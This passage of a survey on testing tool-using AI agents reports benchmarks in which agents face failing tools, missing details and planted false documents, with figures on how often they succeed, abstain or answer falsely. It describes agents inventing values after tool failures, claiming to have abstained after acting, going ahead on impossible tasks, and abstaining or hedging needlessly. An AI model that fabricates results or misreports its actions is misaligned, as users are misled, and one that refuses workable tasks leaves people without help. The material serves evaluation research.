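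**The relation was wrong.** Cho and colleagues found only one such case among the violations they checked, but most of their relations were simple ones about wording. Relations about evidence can depend on a company's policy, as with part payments, and the tester may have misjudged that policy.

**The checker made a mistake.** Repeating the runs can help identify this cause. Many violations caused by a bad alteration recurred in all ten runs, but none of those caused by LLMORPH's trouble with "unknown" did, because the model's wording varied.

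The tester should also check a sample of the pairs that satisfied the relation. Checking only the violations reveals false alarms but never misses.

Comparing two outputs can miss an error when the agent is wrong in the same way both times. In the example with 100 tasks, the checker knew the correct answers. A tester who could only compare the outputs would not notice the 8 tasks that the agent got wrong twice if the two wrong answers matched. Matching errors are more likely when both runs rely on the same false document. An agent that always abstains can also go unnoticed, because its two outputs match.

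### How far a few relations can replace an oracle

In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) measured how much metamorphic relations miss in ordinary software. They made 4,733 mutants of five Java programs, including one that packs items into knapsacks and one that multiplies matrices. After three hours of training, computer science students had up to 90 minutes per program to write relations, and they produced 99 valid ones.

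The researchers compared these relations with two extremes. With no oracle, random tests can detect only crashes. With a perfect oracle, for which the correct program served, they can detect every wrong output that they trigger. If the tests without an oracle detect n₀ mutants, those with one detect n₁, and the relations detect n, then the relations close a share

(n − n₀) / (n₁ − n₀)

of the gap. Each approach used about 1,000 test inputs. On average, 3 to 6 relations were enough to close 90% of the gap, depending on the program. All the relations for a program together closed between 96% and 118%. The figure can exceed 100% because the follow-up cases include inputs that the random tests never tried.

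On their own, more than half of the 99 relations closed at least 50% of the gap, but 14 closed less than 10%. Relations chosen to be unlike each other usually detected more mutants than the same number chosen at random. The relations also exposed three real faults in the original versions of two programs.

This is good evidence that a few different relations can detect most of the faults an oracle would detect in small, well-specified programs, but the figures don't apply to agents. The programs were deterministic and the relations were exact. Liu and colleagues also removed invalid relations before the experiment and checked that the correct programs satisfied the rest, so false alarms could not occur. The planted faults were small edits to code, and nobody knows whether an agent's typical mistakes are as easy to expose.

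### Catching consistent errors

Two additions help with agents that are wrong in the same way every time. One is a relation that requires the output to change. The other is a case with a known answer. With the £500 invoice and the dated correction from 100 units to 80, three faulty agents would fare as follows:

| Agent | Same payment after reordering the documents | Payment falls by a fifth after the correction | Pays £500 on the original invoice |
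|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays the invoice in full | Satisfied | **Violated** | Satisfied |
| Never pays | Satisfied | Satisfied | **Violated** |
| Pays double what the company owes | Satisfied | Satisfied | **Violated** |

The relation that requires a change catches the agent that ignores the delivery note. It misses the agent that pays double, because that agent's payment still falls by a fifth, from £1,000 to £800. Only comparing payments with the known answer catches that agent and the one that never pays.

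Liu and colleagues consider known answers of very limited use for ordinary programs, because testers know the right output for only a few special inputs, such as sin(π/2) = 1. Known answers are more useful for testing agents, because testers can write the documents themselves and so decide the right answer. But invented documents tend to be tidier than real ones, and an agent that handles them correctly may still make a consistent mistake on a scanned delivery note with a handwritten correction. The tester can use the known answers to rule out gross errors and the relations to test the agent on real documents.

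A tester can also run a second agent on the same task and compare the answers. Liu and colleagues discuss the equivalent for ordinary software, using several versions of a program as each other's oracle, and warn that all the versions may share a fault. Two agents built on the same model are especially likely to share one.

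## Results with missing information and failing tools

When a tool fails or a document is missing, an agent can sometimes still finish the task, for example by trying again or using a different source. If nothing within its reach supplies what the task needs, it should ask or abstain. The main results are how often agents succeed when the task is still solvable and how often they make something up when it isn't.

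### ReliabilityBench

Gupta ran ReliabilityBench on 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, and judged each run by its end state. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Each model ran both as a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and as a Reflexion agent, which also reflects on its failures and revises its plan. Gupta tested three levels of rewording, with and without tool faults, and ran every setting twice. Another 320 runs each tested a single kind of fault, bringing the total to 1,280.

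Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original requests and in 141 (88.1%) with the most heavily reworded ones. GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. These figures combine both agent designs and runs with and without tool faults. Each task accounts for 8 of the 160 runs, so two tasks that always failed after rewording could explain Gemini's whole drop.

When tools failed, ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67.3%). This is weak evidence for Gupta's conclusion that the simpler design copes better with stress, because even if every fault were independent of the others, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The evidence is even weaker for Gupta's claim that rate limits are the most damaging fault. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and in 79 of 80 with timeouts.

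Two repeats per setting are enough to estimate roughly the overall baseline disagreement and the share of tasks that an agent completed both times. They are too few to show that a particular task became harder, because even a good agent can easily fail one of two runs by chance. They are also too few for fine comparisons between settings, because each combination of model, design, rewording and fault level has only 40 runs. If 36 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 77% to 96%, and it would be wider if it accounted for repeated runs of the same task.

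### ToolBench-X

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, keeps every task solvable. A script checked candidate tasks by running the tools without the fault and then following the expected way around it, and human reviewers checked the tasks as well. Each task contains one of five kinds of hazard:

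| Hazard | What happens | Average accuracy | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value comes back in an unexpected format | 58% | 73% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation | 42% | 52% |
| Execution failure | A valid call times out or crashes | 33% | 36% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or inconsistent evidence | 32% | 35% |
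| Invocation error | Arguments get lost or changed on the way to the tool | 26% | 28% |

The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 42.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.0%. The comparison between hazards is rough because the researchers assigned each hazard only to tasks that suited it.

To find out why agents failed, Tian and colleagues ran five models on 200 of the tasks under several conditions. With working tools, the models scored roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher. In one condition, agents that had failed a task received a brief explanation of what was wrong with the tools, and in another they received ten more rounds of interaction but no explanation. The explanation raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while the extra rounds raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84.0% with the explanation and 52.0% with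 the extra rounds.

This is good evidence that agents could often have recovered if told what was wrong, but weaker evidence that they failed to detect a problem. A timeout error is a clear sign of failure, but an agent may still misidentify the cause, and explaining the cause can also suggest the remedy. After the first failed call, agents retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and stopped immediately in fewer than 12%. The most accurate models didn't retry consistently more or less often than the others, so accuracy probably depends on whether the response suits the fault.

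### AgentNoiseBench

*AgentNoiseBench* adds user noise and tool noise to τ²-bench and to VitaBench, which simulates everyday services such as deliveries. It also adds tool noise to questions that require several searches. User noise includes vague requests, requests that contradict each other, and requests that drift off topic or contain irrelevant details. Tool noise includes failed calls and responses that are incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded.

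Across 24 models, agents lost an average of 20.8% of their original score when noise was added. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 72% with user noise and to 61% with tool noise. Claude 4.5 Sonnet with extended reasoning fell from 73% to 65% with user noise and to 57% with tool noise. A language model wrote the noise, and the researchers refined its instructions to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent while keeping the tasks solvable, so these drops don't estimate the effect of everyday noise.

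The paper reports that reasoning ability and robustness are only weakly related, and that models with extended reasoning were less robust in most scenarios. The researchers suggest that these models treat noise as meaningful and build elaborate arguments around it. The paper's scores are more mixed. Of the eight models listed both with and without extended reasoning, six lost a smaller share of their score on τ²-bench with tool noise when they used it. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the loss fell from 32% to 22%. The results support the claim that a high score on clean tasks does not guarantee robustness, but not that reasoning makes agents fragile.

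### Faults that give no error message

An agent can at least tell from an error message that something failed. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, measured how much error messages help. They ran each of the 400 tasks in their benchmark, ToolMaze, with working tools and with four kinds of fault. Each fault was either temporary or permanent, and the tool either returned an error or silently returned wrong data in a valid format, such as a negative stock count.

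Even when the prompt warned them that tools might fail, the nine models recovered much less often from silent faults:

| Fault | Recovery with an error message | Recovery without one |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

In some tasks with a permanent fault, the agent had no alternative tool, so it could recover only by stopping. Without the warning, agents rarely completed tasks with silent faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks with working tools. With silent faults, it completed about 6% without the warning and between 25% and 28% with it. The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from between 7% and 9% to 43% for temporary silent faults and 34% for permanent ones. A low score here counts against the agent only if something reveals the fault, such as a negative stock count.

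*AgentNoiseBench* seems to contradict this, since it found failed calls to be the most damaging kind of tool noise and incomplete responses relatively mild. Both results can be right, because the fault that reduces success the most need not be the one that produces the most false answers. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured both success and false answers in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave agents 30 tasks with real files and databases, introduced nine kinds of fault, and compared the final answers with the correct ones. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents got the right answer in only 6.6% of runs, but they admitted failure in 78.1% and gave a false answer in 15.3%. When a tool silently returned only part of the data, agents got the right answer in 39.5% of runs but gave a false answer in 38.3%.

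In one of these runs, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Every number it used was real, so even checking the answer against the tool's output would not have caught the error.

The 38.3% may understate the problem because it covers all 324 runs that were supposed to contain this fault, including those the fault didn't affect. The agent never made the relevant call in 17 runs, and in another 84 the response had nothing to cut.

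The researchers also kept the task and the point of failure fixed and varied only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell only from 37% to 33%, so an error message doesn't help every model equally.

Reasoning before acting seems to help agents avoid false answers. When Kaynar and colleagues had agents act without first writing out their reasoning, the share of runs with false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers barely changed. This is further evidence against the idea that reasoning generally makes agents less robust.

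### What a success rate hides

An agent that invents a figure and one that reports a broken tool both fail the task, so both lower the success rate by the same amount. For the person using the agent, the difference is large. Someone who reads that the sales data is unavailable can look for it elsewhere, while someone who reads a false total has no reason to. Kaynar and colleagues therefore sorted 2,100 runs into three outcomes instead of two:

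| Model | Correct | False answer | Admitted failure or gave no answer | False answers among all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar success rates, but Haiku gave false answers more than three times as often as DeepSeek. About half of Haiku's failures misled the user. Haiku also gave false answers about as often as Llama 3.1 70B, although Haiku was right almost twice as often.

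Language-model judges can apply these three categories fairly reliably. Two judges agreed on 94% of runs, compared with 67% when they sorted runs into more detailed kinds of behaviour.

A success rate is even less useful when the missing value cannot be recovered, because no honest agent can succeed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts about invented people, accounts and devices, such as the balance of a bank account. The only source was a tool that never returned a usable value, no matter how often the model called it.

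In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding it. Nearly all of these responses stated a value. The rate depended mainly on whether the tool reported the failure. It was zero when the tool returned an error status and 45.3% when the tool reported success but replaced the value with a "redacted" marker. Some of these answers may be less serious than they sound, because the count includes responses that repeated the unusable text as if it were the value. Telling a customer that their balance is "redacted" is unhelpful, but it is less likely to mislead them than inventing a sum.

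The rate also depends on the prompt. It was 10.2% when the prompt had no instruction to base the answer on the tool's response, and 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. The CrewAI figure comes from a slightly different procedure, so the two are only roughly comparable. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine such frameworks and found that none includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

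Sometimes the harness more directly causes an agent to invent a result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs with wrong results from 13 models. The share of these runs in which the agent made up a tool's result ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. In 469 of the wrong runs by proprietary models, no tool ran. In 462 of those, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness read the final answer first and ended the run. A tester who sees an invented value should therefore check the log before blaming the model.

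### Removing a detail or a tool

Testers have also removed a detail from the user's request, or a tool that the task depends on. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks. The second task in each pair is the first with one alteration that makes it wrong to go ahead. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the original task and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification on the altered one. If the altered task would change something, as a bank transfer does, the researchers also check that the agent didn't make the change.

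The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4% and GPT-5.5 52.5%. These were among the newest models in any of the experiments described here, but they date from the first half of 2026, so current agents may do better. Four of the eight kinds of change involve missing information, failing tools or conflicting evidence. These are the averages for all 17 models:

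| Change | Passed both versions | Abstained correctly, among pairs whose intact version the agent passed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a required detail from the request | 51% | 63% |
| Leave the agent without a tool it needs | 67% | 78% |
| Make an essential tool fail during the task | 56% | 76% |
| Make sources conflict | 28% | 32% |

When a required detail was missing, agents that could do the original task failed to abstain properly in more than a third of cases, though not always by inventing the detail. Across all the altered tasks, agents went ahead in 19.7% of runs, acted but then claimed to have abstained in 2.6%, and neither acted nor said that they were abstaining in 17.8%. A test that checks only the end state would pass this last group.

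Researchers don't fully agree on how an agent should respond to a missing detail. Under the scoring guide in *UniACE* (2026), the agent can ask the user or explain what is missing, but it can also correctly infer the value from context. For example, if a user asks for the "top 5" results, the agent can set the limit to 5 without asking.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, removed tools automatically. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solve existing benchmark tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. A tool that all three models used isn't always necessary, so people checked 283 of the resulting tasks and found that about 94% were impossible.

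The researchers then asked nine models to judge whether each of 1,036 altered tasks was feasible before starting it. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead in 23.5% of cases and the small model Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks, at 59.6%, compared with 51.1% for GPT-5.5, but it went ahead with 54.6% of the impossible tasks. A ranking by success rate would therefore have put DeepSeek-V4-Pro above GPT-5.5, although it was worse at recognising impossible tasks.

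Some models even gave the right answer without the tools they needed. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned the benchmark's answers in training, which is another reason to test with invented facts.

### Needless abstention

A model that always abstained would have had a perfect score in the experiment on impossible tasks. Sethi and colleagues' test of a proposed remedy has the same problem. They added an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, depending on whether the tool had returned a usable value. This reduced the rate of false values and false excuses from 14.1% to 0.87%. But every tool response in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" and reported the failure would have scored perfectly. Before adopting the instruction, a developer should check that the agent still uses usable tool responses.

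The metamorphic relation therefore has to cover the intact input too, as the pairs in AgentAbstain do. Suppose an agent ignores the evidence and abstains at random with probability p. It passes both halves of the relation with probability

p(1 − p),

which is never more than 25%. An agent that always acts and one that always abstains both score zero.

Evaluations should also report the two halves separately, because models with the same total can have opposite weaknesses. In AgentAbstain, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the intact tasks and 65.4% of the altered ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%. Their paired scores were almost identical, but a company worried about unauthorised payments might prefer Opus, and one whose customers complain about needless questions might prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, with 91.7% and 43.6%. On average, the 17 models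 passed 80.6% of the intact tasks and 59.1% of the altered ones, so they failed more often by acting when they should have abstained.

An agent that fails the intact task may have abstained needlessly, or it may have tried and made a mistake. The tester should record which happened, because the two problems need different remedies. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so some of the failed pairs may be due to chance.

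Making an agent more cautious can reduce the number of correct answers it gives. Kaynar and colleagues added a second model that monitored for signs of trouble, and code that compared the final answer with the tool outputs. Across all four agents, this raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, false answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but correct answers also fell by 5.7. The researchers found that the code had misread some calculations and rejected correct answers. The checks also did little when data was silently truncated, because the second model started monitoring only after an error had appeared. False answers in those cases fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%.

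## Results with false and contradictory documents

A false document gives an agent something to report, which a failed tool or missing document does not, so the agent can finish the task, cite a source and still be wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers usually run an agent on the same question twice, once with sound documents and once after adding false ones or replacing the sound ones with them. These runs are the source and follow-up cases of a metamorphic test, and each pair of conditions tests a relation between the outputs, although researchers mostly don't call the experiments metamorphic.

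### One false document among true records

*DRNOISE* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 research tasks with business records written for the purpose. Each task has one right answer, and two separate chains of records lead to it, but no single record states it. In the noisy version of a task, the researchers add one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer outright. If B is a fixed background collection, E₁ and E₂ are the two chains and F is the false document, the agent searches

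clean: B ∪ E₁ ∪ E₂
noisy: B ∪ E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ {F}.

In one task, the agent must find the supplier whose safety certification was valid on 31 March 2024 and whose three deliveries that month all arrived on time. In the first chain, a directory shows that vendor V-73 is Brindle Components and V-18 is Orison Fabrication. Other records show when each certification expires, who sent each shipment, and when it was due and arrived. The agent can match the vendor codes to work out that only Brindle meets both conditions. The second chain leads to Brindle through payment accounts and records of arrivals at the gate. The false document is a trade-magazine review that names Orison.

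The review gives no delivery times or certification dates, while two chains of records agree against it. The agent therefore has a good reason to prefer the records, and the relation is that its answer should stay the same. The researchers gave five models the same search tool and harness, and ran each on every task three times in both versions:

| Model | Right, clean | Right, noisy | Conditional deference |
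|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

*Conditional deference* is the share of tasks that the agent got right in the clean version but answered with the planted false value in the noisy one. If C is the set of tasks it got right in the clean version and D the set where its noisy answer matches the planted one, conditional deference is

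|C ∩ D| / |C|.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by only 7.3 percentage points, but the model answered few questions correctly to begin with, and it switched to the planted answer on most of those.

Conditional deference also helps separate the effect of the false document from baseline disagreement. An agent might fail a second clean run by chance, but it would not usually give the planted answer. The exceptions are the ten yes/no tasks, where every wrong answer is the planted one. These tasks don't explain the result, because in one run with GPT-5.4 the agent switched to the planted answer on at least 62 of the 71 other tasks it had got right.

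The drop also appeared in a different harness, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the search method with keyword matching, the agent got only 23 clean tasks right, and it switched to the planted answer on all 23.

The grader reads only the final answer. An agent that names Orison but warns that the records disagree therefore gets the same mark as one that gives no warning, although the warning would help a user considerably.

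### How the agents reached the false answer

The researchers examined one set of GPT-5.4 runs more closely. The agent got 81 tasks right in the clean version and 12 in the noisy version. In every noisy run, it retrieved the false document and at least one true record. But it averaged 4.5 searches in the noisy runs, compared with 7.1 in the clean runs, and retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 tasks, compared with 45. A complete chain was not always necessary, since at least 36 of the 81 right answers in the clean version came without one. The agent may have combined records from both chains.

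A simple model in *DRNOISE* shows how even a modest tendency to stop early can cause many errors. Suppose an agent that has seen the false answer needs m more searches to refute it. Before each search, it stops with probability s and gives the false answer. The probability that it ends up giving the false answer is then

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ,

which is 59% if s is 0.2 and m is 4. Raising the limit on searches doesn't help, because the agent has already stopped. The researchers did not estimate s or m for real agents, so the model only illustrates a possible cause.

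Stopping early can't explain every failure. In another supplier task, the records the agent had retrieved by its seventh search showed that Palisade Coatings met both conditions and that a shipment from its rival, Rook Machining, was due at 11:30 but arrived at 12:06. The agent made nine searches, four more than in the clean version, and still answered Rook.

Telling the agent to check its answer helped, but the size of the gain depended on the wording. A general instruction to make sure that the retrieved documents support the answer, and to keep searching, raised accuracy on noisy tasks from 12 to 28 out of 100. An agent can follow this instruction and still fail, because the false review supports the false answer. Accuracy rose to 67 when the prompt warned that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told the agent to rely on the underlying records. A version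 that required at least two such records reached 64. These last two prompts describe the planted document almost exactly, so the results show how accurate GPT-5.4 can be when forewarned. Developers who don't know what the next false document will look like can expect lower accuracy.

The researchers then removed the search and gave GPT-5.4 all of a task's records directly. It got all 100 tasks right without the false document and 91 with it. The model had switched to the planted answer on 68 tasks when it had to search, and it got at least 59 of those right when given the records directly, even with the false document included. The search setting made the difference, though the experiment can't show which part of it. An agent that searches has to decide what to look for and when to stop, without being told which documents matter.

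Two other experiments also suggest that the search itself affects agents' decisions. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' answers seemed to depend more on the order of the first evidence when they searched for it than when they received everything at once. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) gave models identical search results, presented either as the outcome of their own search or for them to judge as an observer. The decision should be the same under both presentations, because who ran the search doesn't affect whether the results suffice. But in some cases where the right decision was to search again, a model made it under only one presentation. In 91.9% of those cases, the model decided correctly as an observer but stuck to its current path when the search was presented as its own.

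### Whether the comparison is fair

In *DRNOISE*, the agent has to assemble the true answer from several records but can copy the false one from a single sentence. The drop may therefore partly reflect a preference for easier answers, whether or not they are true.

The researchers tested this by replacing one chain of records with a report that directly stated the true answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 12 to 63 out of 100, and its conditional deference fell from 84.0% to 35.8%. The objection is therefore largely right about the size of the drop. But 63 is still not a good score, because an agent that saw both reports and picked one at random would score about 50, and this agent could also have used the remaining chain of records to choose between them.

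*EchoSpec* (2026) tests whether false claims disrupt a search or whether any added text would. It adds eight texts that repeat a true claim in one condition and a false claim in another, with identical wording apart from the answer. The false copies led models to abandon correct answers and stop searching, even though the original evidence was still there to find. The study used small Qwen2.5 models, so the result may not hold for stronger agents.

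The imbalance in *DRNOISE* is realistic in one respect, because company records rarely answer the user's question in a single sentence, while a careless summary often does. The accuracy drops in *DRNOISE* are good evidence of how agents handle that situation, but not of how often they go wrong when they encounter an ordinary mistake on the web.

Changing the apparent source of the false claim tests the graded relation that a less credible source should have less influence. When the claim appeared in an anonymous forum post, it misled the agent on 54.3% of the tasks the agent had got right in the clean version, compared with 84.0% when it appeared in the trade review. The forum post also hedged the claim, so the wording may have contributed to the difference. An official audit report misled the agent about as often as the trade review (82.7%), perhaps because the trade review was already convincing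 enough.

### Documents of controlled quality

In *DRNOISE* the true records always remain available. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, instead controlled everything that the agent could find. They replaced the search tool with a simulator in which a language model writes one short document for each query. The document can vary in three ways:

- **Trustworthiness** is whether the source looks credible. An untrustworthy document comes from a site known for misleading content and reads like clickbait, even if its facts are correct.
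- **Relevance** is whether the document addresses the agent's query.
- **Factuality** is whether its claims are true.

In one scenario, all documents are good in all three respects. In six others, only half or none of them are good in one respect. Rousseau and colleagues ran 12 systems in these seven scenarios on 200 questions from each of two datasets, for a total of 33,600 runs. Six of the systems were versions of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and the rest used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. All are much weaker than current agents, but they failed in usefully different ways. This is how four of them did when every document was false:

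| System | Right, good documents | Right, false documents | Abstained | Ran out of searches | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 80.2% | 10.5% | 0% | 0% | 89.5% |
| SpiqaDR | 61.0% | 4.8% | 15.2% | 0% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71.0% | 29.0% | 45.0% | 0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2% | 24.2% | 4.0% | 63.5% | 8.2% |

The last three columns also refer to false documents. Search-R1 almost always gave a confident wrong answer, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer at low effort and, at high effort, kept searching until it reached the 100-search limit.

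False documents were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR abstained in 38.0% of runs when no document was relevant, but in only 15.2% when the documents were relevant but false. Making sources look untrustworthy had no clear effect on Search-R1, which answered 79.0% correctly. GPT-5-mini at high effort ran out of searches in 62.7% of runs when the sources looked untrustworthy, compared with 32.0% when they looked credible.

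Human annotators agreed with most of the labels, but in 13 of 69 judgements of supposedly accurate documents, the annotator thought the document contained errors. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the wrong answers in the good scenario.

### A score that gives credit for caution

Accuracy treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike, so Rousseau and colleagues propose a *reliability-aware score*. Let T, R and F be the shares of documents that are trustworthy, relevant and factual. The reliability of the evidence is

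ρ = T × R × F.

A right answer scores 1, and a wrong or malformed answer scores 0. An agent that abstains or runs out of searches scores 1 − ρ.

Suppose half the documents are false and the rest of their properties are good, so that ρ = 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agent gets five of ten questions right, abstains on three and answers two wrongly. Its average score is

(5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.65.

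The same ten outcomes would score 0.5 if all the documents were reliable and 0.8 if none were. Caution therefore raises the score more as the evidence gets worse, which is sensible.

The scoring also has a flaw, because an agent that always abstains gets a perfect score when every document is false. By the figures in the table, GPT-5-mini at high effort scores 0.92 with false documents and only 0.63 with good ones, mainly because it gets full credit for running out of searches. Users are unlikely to consider that reliable. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining and running out of searches are different behaviours and report them separately. A paired criterion like AgentAbstain's would give no credit for always abstaining or for running out of searches.

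### When memory supplies the answer

GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly when given wholly false documents. HotpotQA is an older question set based on Wikipedia, and the model's training data probably included much of that material. On BrowseComp-Plus, a newer and harder set, the systems answered almost no questions correctly in the same scenario.

Rousseau and colleagues then asked the questions without any search tool. GPT-5-mini at medium effort got 66% of the HotpotQA questions right and 2% of the others. Most of its right answers in the scenario with false documents could therefore have come from memory.

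The reliability-aware score gives such an answer full credit, but the answer is hard to interpret. The model may have compared the documents with what it knew and rejected them, which is useful behaviour. It may also have repeated a memorised answer without weighing the documents, in which case it would look just as robust when its memory was out of date and the documents were right.

Running the questions without search can also reveal harm that the model's correct answers from memory would otherwise hide. Search-R1 answered 32% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without documents. With false documents, it answered 42 of all 400 questions correctly. Even if all 42 were from HotpotQA, that would be only 21% of its 200 questions, so the false documents must have made the model miss some questions it could answer from memory.

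A tester can use the same check to sort questions before an experiment:

- If the model doesn't know the answer, a right answer in the experiment has to come from the documents or from luck.
- If it knows the right answer, false documents test whether they can displace it.
- If it is confident of a wrong answer, accurate documents should change its mind.

*Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) selects questions of the third type. It has the model answer each question without tools, asks whether the model stands by its answer, and keeps the question if the model confirms a wrong answer. Testers can write their own material for the first type, as *DRNOISE* does with its suppliers.

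### False conclusions in long reports

Research agents often have to write reports, where a false claim can affect the conclusion without being the answer to a single question. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues gave agents 100 such tasks. For each task, they had a language model invent a false conclusion and write documents to support it. In one task, the question is how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The documents claim that the chemistry program Gaussian has a new keyword that solves the problem and that 92% of research groups in the field use it.

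The experiments covered two open-source harnesses, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion rather than just mentioning it. No report did so without a misleading document, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more had little further effect, with averages of 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five.

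The contrast shows clearly that the document caused the adoption. The 0% is weak evidence of how accurate the agents normally are, because a model is very unlikely to invent that Gaussian keyword by itself. The reports without a misleading document may have contained many other errors.

Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools all judged it misleading. Three of those models also powered the agents. This is strong evidence that an agent that can check a claim will not necessarily do so during a longer task. Because of this selection, the test contains only falsehoods that models can catch, so subtler ones might do more damage.

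### When the false document arrives

Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document was in the first search results, and in 85.5% when Zhu and colleagues added it to the last results before the agent wrote its report. Whether a document is true does not depend on when it turns up, so a tester could require similar conclusions in both cases. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the agent could not look for contrary evidence after the last search, but it could still have left out or qualified a claim it had not checked.

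The document's position in a list of results made almost no difference, but its apparent source mattered. Adoption averaged 61.0% when the document came from a prestigious-sounding institution and 46.2% when it came from an obscure one. Documents written like scientific papers misled agents in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for social-media posts. Some of this gap may reflect content, because the posts were shorter and less detailed.

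Agents can differ in how often they retrieve misleading documents as well as in how often they adopt the conclusions. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow retrieved a misleading document in 94% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 80.9% of those, or 76% of all tasks (0.94 × 0.809). WebThinker retrieved one in only 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all tasks. Most of WebThinker's advantage therefore came from retrieving misleading documents less often, and it could disappear with a different search engine.

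Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, adopted the conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The researchers had to supply these documents through the system's interface for local sources because they couldn't alter its web search. These figures are harder to compare with the others, since an agent may have good reason to trust material that seems to come from its user.

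Zhu and colleagues also tried two defences on DeerFlow: a prompt to treat retrieved claims as unverified, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without them, adoption ranged from 60% to 76%, depending on the model. With both, it fell to 15% for the best model but only to 62% for the worst, which did better with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same collection, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

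### Conflicts with no clear winner

All of these experiments have a known correct answer. When reputable sources disagree and nothing resolves the disagreement, the agent should report it, and a tester has to judge how well the agent does so.

Cattan and colleagues studied false and contradictory documents using 458 questions and the web pages that Google returned for them. The pages contained genuine misinformation for only 5 of the questions, which helps to explain why other researchers plant their own. The results also show why testers can't just check whether a response contains the right answer. When asked when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out, one model correctly said that it premiered on 4 April 2017, but then gave a wrong date from another page as a separate release date.

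Models can also respond as if sources conflict when they don't. In a sample of 40 poor responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash often hedged when the sources agreed or when one was merely out of date. Having it classify the conflict before answering raised its success on genuine controversies from 36% to 73%, but success on questions without a conflict fell from 78% to 75%. That drop is about six questions and may be chance, but testers should check for this kind of side effect.

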